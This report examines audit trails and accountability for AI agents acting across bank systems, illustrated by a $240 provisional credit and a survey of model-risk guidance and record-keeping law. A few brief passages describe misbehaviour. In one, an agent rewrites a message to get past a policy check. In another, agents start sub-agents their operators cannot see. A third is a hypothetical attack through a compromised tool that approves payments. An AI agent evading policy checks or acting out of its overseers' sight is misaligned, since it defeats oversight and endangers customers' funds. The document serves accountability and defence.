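# Audit trails and accountability for automated agents that act across multiple systems

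## What an audit trail must show when an agent works in several systems

An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which someone who was not there can establish who did what, when, on whose authority and with what result. Organisations have mostly used audit trails on computer systems to hold employees to account and to work out what happened after a failure. Many now also give work to automated agents, which are software that chooses and carries out a series of actions in other systems towards a goal that somebody gave it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, usually chooses the actions.

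Much of the appeal of agents is that they can work across systems. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's article for FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, describes agents that analyse data, decide within set limits and coordinate actions across several systems with little human involvement. But each system keeps its own log, and the agent's action may appear under a different name in each. Someone who asks a month later why a customer received $240 may find four log entries, each under a different name.

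### Terms

Each entry in an audit trail records an event, such as a tool call (an agent's request to another program), an approval or a payment. *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a 1995 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends recording the time of the event, the user ID, the program or command that started the event, and the result. Most logs still contain roughly this information.

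An audit trail must allow reconstruction, which means working out from the records alone what an agent did and under whose authority. One definition in NIST's *audit trail* glossary entry requires a record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of a sequence of events from beginning to end. One definition in the *audit log* entry requires only a chronological record of system activities, so a log can meet that definition and be accurate in every line without allowing reconstruction.

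The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A service account is a login for software rather than a person, and several programs often share one. The accountable owner is the named person who answers for what an agent does and has the authority to change or stop it. The principal and the owner are often different people, because an employee may set an agent to work without having the authority to change it. According to the 1995 handbook, employees can be expected to behave better when they know that a trail tracks their actions. This effect does not extend to software, which is one reason an agent's audit trail has to lead to a person.

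A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or calls to do part of a task. The difference is only one of position, as Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out, so the same software can be an agent in one task and a sub-agent in the next. (Their text is a working draft for the IETF, the internet standards body, and this version expired in November 2026.)

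### What documentation and monitoring leave out

Banks already keep extensive records about the models they rely on as part of model risk management, which involves inventorying, testing, approving, monitoring and documenting those models. These records are easily mistaken for an audit trail.

Documentation describes a model and its history. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, a summary of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, it includes recommendations, exceptions and changes to a model. Developers also publish model cards, which are short standard descriptions of what a model is for and how it performed in tests. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls model cards snapshots at a point in time.

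Monitoring tracks a model's performance over many cases. KPMG describes the purpose of monitoring models that a bank buys from a vendor as checking that they remain accurate, fit for purpose and reliable. A monitoring report might show that a fraud model was right 97% of the time in November, but it would not show what happened to one customer's money on a particular evening.

An audit trail must record more than an agent's individual actions, as a scenario invented by Ojewale and colleagues shows. A bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage, the customer follows the advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the product unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was live, which instructions and settings it ran with, and who approved the release. In many organisations those facts are scattered across configuration files, developers' tools and email threads.

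Ojewale and colleagues' proposed remedy is an audit trail of the model's history, from the choice of a base model through training and approval to release. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) object in *Auditable Agents* that this trail records events such as the start of a training run and the completion of a deployment, but not tool calls, retries or hand-offs to a sub-agent. The objection is fair, but a record of the agent's actions can be linked to the model's history. If the entry for a payment includes the agent's version, an investigator can look up who approved that version and on what evidence.

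### The running example: a disputed charge of $240

Customers of a US bank sometimes dispute charges on their debit cards. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, covers debit-card purchases in shops, according to *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, an article in the Federal Reserve periodical Consumer Compliance Outlook. A bank that takes more than 10 business days to investigate (20 for a new account) generally has to give the customer a provisional credit, which returns the disputed money to the account during the investigation. Examiners have found that some banks gave the credit late or not at all and others left out the interest, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*. An outsider may well want to check such a credit.

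At 17:20 on Tuesday 10 November 2026, an analyst starts an agent on a list of 40 disputed charges, and at 17:30 she goes home. The agent waits for the evening file of card transactions, which arrives at 18:30, then works down the list. One of the disputes is over a $240 charge at a shop that the customer denies visiting. The agent reads the case in the customer-records system, calls a sub-agent that checks for fraud, posts a provisional credit in the ledger and emails the customer. These four steps take 14 seconds and leave four log lines.

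| System | Time on the line | Name on the line | Event on the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer records | 10 Nov, 18:36:07 | p.nowak (the analyst) | Viewed case D-20417 |
| Fraud check | 10 Nov, 23:36:11 UTC | svc-fraud-02 (a service account) | Scored card ending 4471: fraud likely |
| Ledger | 10 Nov, 18:36:16 | integration-shared (a shared integration account) | Posted provisional credit of $240.00 to account ending 8830 |
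| Email service | 10 Nov, 18:36:21 | disputes (a mailbox) | Sent one message to the customer's address |

No system has malfunctioned, but no line names the agent. The customer-records line is the most misleading of the four, because it shows the analyst using the system an hour after she left the building. The agent had used her login, a practice known as impersonation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that systems often log an agent's call in a form indistinguishable from the user's own, though it gives no count. The ledger line names the shared integration account, but several of the bank's programs post through that account, so the line doesn't show which of them issued the credit.

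### The questions a trail must answer

An investigator who picks up the $240 credit needs answers to six questions:

1. Which agent acted, and which version of it?
2. For whom did it act?
3. Under what permission?
4. On what information?
5. With what effect?
6. Who answers for it?

Nian and colleagues use a slightly different list, in which an auditor has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The list above omits compliance because it is a judgement that somebody makes by comparing the permission, the information and the effect with the bank's rules. The trustworthiness of the evidence affects all six answers.

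**Agent and version.** The four lines don't include the agent's identity or version. Adding a product name would not be enough, because the bank may have had three copies of the agent running that evening, or may have changed its instructions at noon. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish each running copy of an agent, since otherwise nobody can separate the actions of identical copies.

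**Principal.** One line names the analyst, who did start the work, but a reader cannot tell whether she opened the case herself or software opened it for her. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, requires the record to distinguish a user from an agent acting for that user. None of the other three lines can be traced to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls like these, which come from a valid account but which nobody can connect to a task that a human authorised.

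The same paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The paper concludes that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. The figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the other 72% includes any organisation that can trace its agents in most of its environments but not all.

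**Permission.** Suppose the bank requires a person's approval for any provisional credit above $200. The ledger line has no field for approvals, so the examiner cannot tell whether nobody approved this credit or somebody did and the ledger did not record it. Nian and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes of a check against a rule: compliance, violation, and undecidable from the record. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that appears in none of the relevant entries, the rule stays undecidable however many events the system logs.

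These lines don't fully show what information the agent used. The customer-records line shows that someone opened case D-20417, but not what the file contained. If a colleague corrects the file the next morning, an investigator will see a different version from the one the agent read. The fraud line includes a result but none of the inputs, and nothing shows whether the agent took the result into account.

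**Effect.** The lines cover this best. They show that the bank credited $240 and sent one email. But they leave out the wording of the email, and it matters whether the customer was told that the credit was provisional. They also leave out any failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the record shows only the final "sent", an auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent got around the policy.

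An audit trail must also show the **accountable owner**, because the names in the log entries don't establish who that is. The analyst started the agent, somebody else configured it, and a third person may look after the shared ledger account. A 2025 article by Nirupam Samanta, published by ISACA, the professional body for IT auditors, lists who owns an agent's decision among the questions auditors still struggle with.

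The four lines are also hard to find. One has a case number, one a card number, one an account number and one an email address, and the fraud check's clock is five hours ahead of the others. A patient investigator with access to all four systems could probably match the lines for this customer. But if the agent took as long on each of the other 39 disputes, it produced about 160 lines in ten minutes, while other programs were posting through the same ledger account. Some matches would be guesses unless the systems had passed along a common value, known as a trace identifier.

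### Why agents make an old problem worse

Shared accounts and scattered logs existed before agents. A conventional program that posts refunds every night through the shared account leaves a ledger line with as little information as the one above. But that program takes the same steps every night, so anyone can find out what it did by reading its code. Samanta similarly contrasts ordinary service accounts, which are fairly predictable and work within tight limits, with agents, which receive a task and work out how to do it, more as an employee would.

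An agent's steps are not written down in advance. On the next disputed charge, a bank's agent might skip the fraud check or read the customer's older cases first. Running the agent again will not establish what it did the first time. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model or small changes in its surroundings. The bank may never recover details it did not record at the time.

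Sub-agents add steps between a person's request and its effect. The same guidance notes that agents may start secondary tasks and further agents in ways their operators do not always see. In its hypothetical example, several agents approve payments together and one payment turns out wrong. Each agent did a small part and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can say which component or design choice caused the error. The records of the $240 credit already have a similar gap, because the fraud line shows a service account scoring a card but not that another agent requested the score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that intermediate agents may also discard or summarise the task that the human authorised. Detail can also be lost when a sub-agent's results are summarised for the main agent. If the main agent's record reads only "fraud check done", *SARC* would count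 the entry as a log in form only, because it hides who acted, for whom and with what authority.

Speed adds to the risk. All 40 credits could post before anyone looked at the first, and if the agent had misread the transaction file, all 40 could be wrong. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, an opinion piece in *American Banker*, Galletti (2026) similarly says that an unexpected action may be hard to spot in real time and that the problems can compound while the agent keeps working. Logging everything only partly helps. The Australian Signals Directorate observes that agents' long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, which are often repetitive and loosely structured, making it hard to extract anything useful from them.

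Agents may also act long after the request. South mentions tasks that run hours or days after the user's instruction, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe a purchasing agent that manages stock for weeks while policies and approvals change. In the example the delay was little more than an hour, but permissions can change even in that time. If the bank had withdrawn the analyst's authority over disputes at 18:00, a ledger that never checked that authority would have produced the same line at 18:36. The record must show the permission in force when the agent acted, which may differ from the permission at the time of the request.

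Putting the agent's name on every line would be a large improvement, but a name can also mislead. In another of the Australian guidance's hypothetical cases, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through it. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action. To detect the attack, an investigator would have to look further back in the record and find that no employee had asked for the payments.

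## What model risk guidance asks for

The main US supervisory guidance on models leaves out agents, so it doesn't specify which records a bank should keep about them. Supervisory guidance is a regulator's published view of good practice. It lacks the force of law, but examiners, the officials who inspect banks, draw on it when deciding what to ask. A later text covers agents, but it is written for examiners and sets no expectations for banks.

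The main text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2 after its cover letter. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC's version is OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote in 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. The OCC also withdrew three other documents that day, including the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

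### Which software counts as a model

In SR 26-2, the three agencies define a model as a complex calculation method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. The 2011 definition was broader because it did not include the word "complex" and also covered methods based on mathematical theories.

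Agents fit either definition awkwardly. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, so one could argue that it counts. But the agent that handled the disputed $240 charge produced a ledger entry and an email, and neither is an estimate. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content) and agentic AI (their term for agents) from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

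According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on any tool that the guidance does not cover. The exclusion therefore leaves a bank responsible for controlling its agents and for working out how to do so.

A single task can involve systems both inside and outside the guidance's scope. Suppose the fraud-checking sub-agent gets its score from a conventional statistical model trained on past card fraud. That model is within the scope of SR 26-2, so a bank that follows the guidance would test it, monitor it and probably list it in an inventory. The sub-agent that requested the score and the main agent that received it are both outside the scope. The bank could therefore have good records of the fraud model's accuracy but no record of how its score led to a $240 credit on 10 November.

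The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They reason that smaller banks typically have internal practices suited to their size, though the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or with activities outside traditional community banking. The threshold makes no formal difference for agents, which are out of scope at banks of any size. In practice, though, a large bank can extend its existing model risk procedures to agents, while a small bank may have few to extend.

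### Roles, records and vendors

A bank can apply SR 26-2 to its agents by analogy, but the guidance is less detailed than the 2011 text.

The agencies favour clear responsibilities "with well-defined accountability" and attention to conflicts of interest, for instance between the people who develop a model and the people who validate it (check that it performs as expected). They consider it sound practice to identify the individuals responsible for key activities, from development through validation to monitoring. Internal audit, where it takes part, evaluates whether the whole process is rigorous. The agencies also describe "effective challenge", which is criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed.

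No single person in this scheme is accountable for the model as a whole. Under SR 11-7, the model owner had ultimate accountability for the model's use and performance within the bank's policies. Losing that role matters more for an agent than for a model that only produces a number. If an agent starts posting wrong credits at 18:36, a list of the people who developed, validated and monitored it doesn't identify who has the authority to stop it.

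The agencies call a model inventory "common industry practice". They write that an effective inventory has enough information for the bank to understand its model risks, both for each model and in aggregate, but they do not list what each entry should contain. SR 11-7 had a long list, including the model's purpose, restrictions on its use, the source of its inputs, the date of its last update, any exceptions to policy, and the names of the people responsible for developing and validating it. A bank could use most of that list for agents today. But even a full inventory has only one entry per model, so it can show what an agent was allowed to do but doesn't record its individual actions.

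SR 26-2 has a two-sentence passage on documentation and never uses the phrase "audit trail". The passage describes documentation as an aid to continuity, to tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions, and to fixing problems with models. SR 11-7 gave banks a test they could apply, which was that documentation should be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its assumptions. An outsider who relies on an audit trail is in a similar position, but wants to know about one action rather than the model in general.

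The passage on vendors is more useful for agents, because a bank's agent often runs on a language model that another company trained. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methodology, but they hold that the principles of model risk management still apply. Sound practice includes learning about the product's design, development data and performance, and monitoring the product over time. If the bank customises the product, it should also document, justify and evaluate the changes.

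For an agent, the adjustments would include the instructions the bank wrote, the tools it connected and the limits it set, such as a rule that a person must approve any credit above $200. In the mortgage scenario that Ojewale and colleagues invented, such details were scattered across configuration files and email threads. A bank that treated every change to an agent's instructions as a customisation of a vendor model would have them in one place, with a reason for each. This goes further than the agencies ask but needs no new method.

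### What happens if a bank ignores the guidance

The agencies state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The accompanying footnote cites the agencies' 2021 rules on guidance in general, so this policy is not specific to model risk. Under the same footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from insufficient management of model risk.

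"Unsafe or unsound" is a legal term, and two of the three agencies, the OCC and FDIC, have since redefined it. The new rule took effect on 2 November 2026, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine Unsafe or Unsound Practices*, a client alert from the law firm Crowell. Crowell says the rule changes what federal examiners need to bring an enforcement action, but not the standards of prudent risk management that apply to a bank, examiners' discretion over its ratings, or its exposure to state supervisors.

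The OCC revised its enforcement manuals at the same time. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reproduces a statement by Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency. Gould wants examiners and banks to prioritize material financial risks and substantive violations of law over concerns about "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks".

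Because an audit trail is documentation, the OCC now seems less likely to raise a national bank's poor trails with it until something else has gone wrong. If the agent posts the provisional credit too late, for example, the bank may have broken the law under Regulation E, whether or not anyone can explain the delay. With a poor trail, the bank could not easily show which program was at fault or how many other customers had waited too long. Statutes and rules that require particular records also still apply, regardless of what the guidance leaves out.

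### The OCC's framework for examiners

In May 2026 the OCC warned in its Semiannual Risk Perspective, a regular report on threats to banks, that AI was making fraud and cyberattacks easier. In *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the law firm Goodwin took the report as a sign that guidance would follow. The OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November, but wrote it for its own examiners.

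The OCC now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, a term it took from a recent presidential executive order. The term covers systems of any capability, including a modest customer-service chatbot. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of SI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly.

The framework mainly covers the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. According to a footnote, the April guidance applies to SI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic SI. The OCC reasons that SI can introduce or amplify risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, so it tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk.

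The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. The examples below apply them to the agent that handled the $240 dispute.

1. Purpose: the actions that the agent may carry out, such as posting a provisional credit.
2. Risk: the consequences if an output or action is not fit for purpose, for instance a credit to the wrong account.
3. Control: measures that may prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions, such as an approval for larger credits.
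4. Oversight: who monitors the agent and who is accountable for its use.
5. Resilience: the bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure while critical business continues.
6. Assurance: evidence that the controls continue to work.

The OCC illustrates how a bank might sort uses of SI into risk tiers. The bank may classify them by their potential consequences, how much agency it has transferred to the software and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. SR 26-2 would class neither as a model, because the agent follows fixed rules and the drafting tool is presumably generative. Potential consequences are a better basis than technical sophistication for deciding which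 agents need a detailed audit trail, because investigators care about the effects of an action.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors that may matter, including reversibility, customer impact, data sensitivity and the scope of the agent's permissions. The disputes agent would rank fairly high on several of these because it changes a customer's balance and reads personal records. The bank can reverse a provisional credit, but it can't unsend an email in which the agent told the customer the credit was permanent.

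The OCC is more specific about owners and inventory than the three agencies were in April. According to Morrison Foerster's description of the governance component, the board and senior management may identify accountable executives and "use-case owners", and a complete inventory may support them. Approval may also be necessary at important points in a system's life. Having an owner for each use case suits agents well because the same agent software might handle disputes in one department and draft marketing letters in another, and the person who can judge the first use may know nothing about the second.

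The inventory may link each system to its owner and permitted purpose. A bank may document what the agent should and should not do, which data and systems it may access, which actions it could take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The list also includes "who or what may invoke it", which is important where agents call other agents. If the bank has recorded that only the disputes agent may call the fraud checker, a request from any other program is a warning sign. But the log line for the fraud check on the $240 credit doesn't record the caller, so nobody could compare it with the inventory.

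The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an action before the agent executes it. A human "on the loop" monitors the agent and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The analyst was doing neither, because she had been home for an hour when the $240 credit posted. A colleague might have been watching the queue, but 40 disputes in ten minutes leaves 15 seconds for each, which is probably too little time to intervene. A bank that relies on this kind of monitoring needs a record of who was watching and what they could see. Without one, an examiner would have to rely on the bank's own account.

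Several other components involve records indirectly. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's data governance may extend to data that the system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Internal reports may cover control exceptions, incidents, significant changes and compensation to customers, along with the accountable owners. A bank that did all this would collect much of the information needed for an audit trail, but the records would fit together only if the bank had planned for it.

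One of the sixteen components is "Documentation and auditability." The OCC places it under the assurance pillar, alongside testing, vendor risk and internal audit, and says the pillar's purpose is to provide evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. Such evidence is valuable, but a bank can have it and still be unable to reconstruct an individual action. For example, a bank might have test results from October showing that the approval rule stopped every credit above $200, but no way to tell who approved the $240 credit in November, or whether anyone did.

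Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected even to assess themselves against the framework. The framework uses "may" and "could" throughout, where a rule would use "must". Reuters reporter Pete Schroeder notes that although the document is not binding, banks typically comply closely with such guidance (Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). Compliance officers also have a reason to prepare answers, since the framework shows them what examiners may ask.

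### State examiners

The OCC supervises only national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September 2026, the umbrella group of those agencies published its own playbook for inspecting AI, with questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

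The 79% is a share of the number of banks, so it indicates how many the playbook could reach. It doesn't measure the states' share of banking activity, because most US banks are small. Most of the banks the playbook could reach are well below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. If a small state-chartered bank buys a disputes agent from a vendor, state examiners may therefore be the first officials to ask it about AI.

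### Guidance in other countries

Britain, Canada and Singapore have all taken a broader approach than the US agencies did in April.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA's definition of a model resembles the American one but allows the output to be qualitative, so a system that produces text can count as a model. The statement does not mention agents by name, but the PRA asks banks to consider treating complex rule-based methods similarly to models if they materially affect business decisions.

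SS1/23 is also stricter about people and records. A bank has to make a senior manager responsible for its overall model risk framework. The bank's documentation should let an independent expert understand how a model works and replicate its results. Replication is a sensible standard for a statistical model, which normally gives the same answer to the same input, but it is much harder to meet for an agent because the bank can't count on reproducing its runs.

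Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Under the guideline, an institution's model inventory names each model's owner and records its version, approved uses and known limitations. The version is particularly useful for agents because it can link a logged payment to the right inventory entry, and so to an owner.

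The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) went furthest in addressing agents explicitly. In November 2025 it consulted on AI risk management guidelines that would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. The draft makes boards and senior management responsible for oversight, and calls for an inventory of AI uses and controls proportionate to the risk of each use. MAS guidelines are not law, and departing from them is not an offence, but how well a firm observes them can affect MAS's assessment of the firm.

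The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, published a report on monitoring AI adoption in October 2025. The report is mainly about what authorities should track across the financial system, such as dependence on a few suppliers, so it is of little help to a bank deciding what to log.

| Document | Agents covered? | Records | Owner | Binding force |
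| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011, now replaced) | Not named | Detailed inventory; documentation that a newcomer can follow | Model owner | Guidance only |
| SR 26-2 (US, April 2026) | No, expressly excluded | Inventory and documentation, with no list of contents | Individuals responsible for key activities | Guidance only; supervisors may act on unsafe practices and breaches of law |
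| OCC framework (US, November 2026) | Yes | Purpose and limits of each use; inventory; a component on documentation and auditability | Accountable executives and use-case owners | None; a resource for examiners |
| SS1/23 (UK, in effect since 2024) | Not named, but the definition is wide | Inventory; documentation that lets an expert replicate results | Senior manager for the whole framework | Supervisory expectation |
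| E-23 (Canada, in effect from May 2027) | Through a definition that includes AI | Inventory with owner, version, uses and limitations | Model owner | Supervisory expectation |
| MAS draft (Singapore, November 2025) | Yes | Inventory of AI uses | Board and senior management | Guidelines; observance can affect MAS's assessment |

All six documents are mainly about what a bank knows about its systems. None of the records in the table would by itself show who authorised the $240 credit, but keeping them would make it easier for a bank to build an audit trail that could.

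### The dispute over leaving agents out

The US agencies say they excluded agents because the technology is new and changing quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, summarises the regulators' position as a judgement that progress is too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. SR 11-7 stayed in force for fifteen years, and guidance on agents that named particular controls in 2026 might be out of date long before anyone replaced it. Banks would then have to keep following it or explain to examiners why they had stopped.

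There is also evidence that banks read guidance as stricter than it is. According to a note in OCC Bulletin 2026-13, the OCC had to clarify in 2025 that its model risk guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to" require community banks to validate their models every year. If small banks could mistake non-binding guidance for an annual requirement, they might also treat a suggested list of log fields for agents as mandatory and spend money on records of little use for their own agents.

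Supporters of restraint can also argue that examiners can do their job without new rules. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, writes in an opinion article that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely (Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). The bank's legal duties also stay the same, so a customer has the same right to a provisional credit whether an employee or an agent posts it.

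American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, objects that the April guidance leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. Few people used generative AI in 2021 and there was little to sue over, so almost any later number of lawsuits would be a large percentage increase. The figure also doesn't show how many of the lawsuits involved banks or agents. The insurance gaps are a stronger argument, because a bank that can't pass the cost of an agent's mistake to an insurer has more reason to want a clear standard in advance.

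A more specific complaint is that examiners fill the gap informally. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* asserts that every routine examination by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC now includes questions about AI governance. This is weak evidence, because CIMCON relies on other people's reporting and sells risk-management software to banks, so it benefits if they worry about examinations. But the OCC has prepared sixteen components for its examiners, so it probably expects them to raise the subject. Examiners could then ask a bank about its agents' records with no published standard for a good answer, and two examiners might want different things.

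Federal agencies excluded agents from their guidance during 2026, but the state attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September want lawmakers to take the opposite approach, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

The OCC's November framework partly addresses the complaint. National banks can now read what their examiners may consider instead of learning it during the examination. But they have no assurance that following the framework will satisfy examiners, because the OCC says the framework sets no expectations. Banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC can treat it only as a hint, since it is a guide for another agency's examiners.

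Rapid change in the technology is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements, such as a fixed log format or a mandatory method of supervising agents, but a much weaker reason to avoid requirements that describe a result. An investigator today still wants everything that NIST's handbook recommended logging in 1995. Regulators could state that a bank should be able to establish which agent made a payment, for whom and with whose approval, and leave the method to the bank. That guidance would probably remain useful through several generations of agents.

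If such a requirement covered every action of every agent, banks would have to keep elaborate records even for software that only tidies up meeting notes. Limiting it to actions with serious consequences, along the lines of the OCC's risk tiers, would remove most of that burden. The agencies could still take up the question. In April they announced plans to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including agents.

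## Record-keeping duties that apply whatever the model guidance says

Most binding record-keeping duties apply to an activity, such as lending, trading, making payments or handling personal data, so a bank that uses an agent for one of these activities still has the duties. The same is true of brokerage firms. FINRA's *GenAI* describes FINRA's rules as intentionally technology-neutral and lists recordkeeping among the duties that generative AI can affect.

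The EU AI Act's logging duties, by contrast, depend on the technology as well as the use, so a bank has to classify an agent before it knows whether the duties apply.

### The EU AI Act

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as consumer credit scoring, or under Annex I, which lists product-safety laws for things like lifts and medical devices. When a bank's agent is high-risk, it will usually be because of Annex III.

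The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help the supplier and the user monitor the system. Beyond that, the article leaves the choice of events open. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

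The provider, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, must keep the logs, and so must the deployer, which uses the system. Under Article 19, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* has the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for a system whose mistakes take years to surface. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation they already hold under financial services law.

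Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for much longer, ten years. So two years after a bad decision, an authority might be able to read how the system works but find no record of what it did.

The words "under their control" matter when several companies run an agent together. Suppose a European bank rents a credit-scoring agent that runs on a vendor's servers. The vendor may hold the log of tool calls, while the bank holds the logs of its ledger and email service. The articles cover only logs that the high-risk system itself generates, so they may not apply to the ledger and email logs. They also don't require the vendor and the bank to use a common identifier.

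In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. They apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. The regulation did not change the wording of the three logging articles. If a private company's system is already in use when the duties start to apply, it is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Banks may replace the language model behind an agent several times a year, so a bank that wants to rely on this exemption would need a dated record of changes to the agent.

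A European bank's disputes agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists scoring a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan or mortgage as high-risk, but not handling complaints after a loan decision, as long as the system doesn't evaluate creditworthiness itself. Handling a disputed card charge is even less like credit scoring. The fraud-checking sub-agent would probably not be high-risk either, because the entry on credit scoring has an exception for fraud detection, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes. An agent can therefore move money in customers' accounts without being subject to the Act's logging articles.

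### Brokerage records

In the United States, Rule 17a-4 governs how brokerage firms preserve their records. Until 2023 a firm that kept records electronically had to use "write once, read many" (WORM) storage, which nobody can rewrite or erase. Amendments in the Federal Register (2022) added an alternative, an audit trail that lets the firm recreate an original record after someone modifies or deletes it. According to a staff FAQ from the SEC, the securities regulator, firms had to comply with the amended rule from 3 May 2023. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) adds that a firm can apparently use the audit trail for some records and WORM storage for the rest.

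This rule uses "audit trail" narrowly, to mean a time-stamped history of the changes to one record, including every modification and deletion and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible. Suppose a brokerage's agent enters an order for 500 shares and then corrects it to 50. The trail must preserve both versions and the time of the correction, but it need not show why the agent placed the order or who asked for it.

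A companion rule, 17a-3, requires the firm's record of a customer's order to identify any person who entered or accepted it for the customer. The drafters had people in mind. If an automated agent works under a representative's login, the record will probably name the representative, who may never have seen the order.

Firms must keep their ledgers for six years, and their order records and business communications for three. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years. An agent's emails to customers about the firm's business are plainly business communications. It is less clear whether messages between an agent and its sub-agent count as internal communications, but a cautious firm would keep them.

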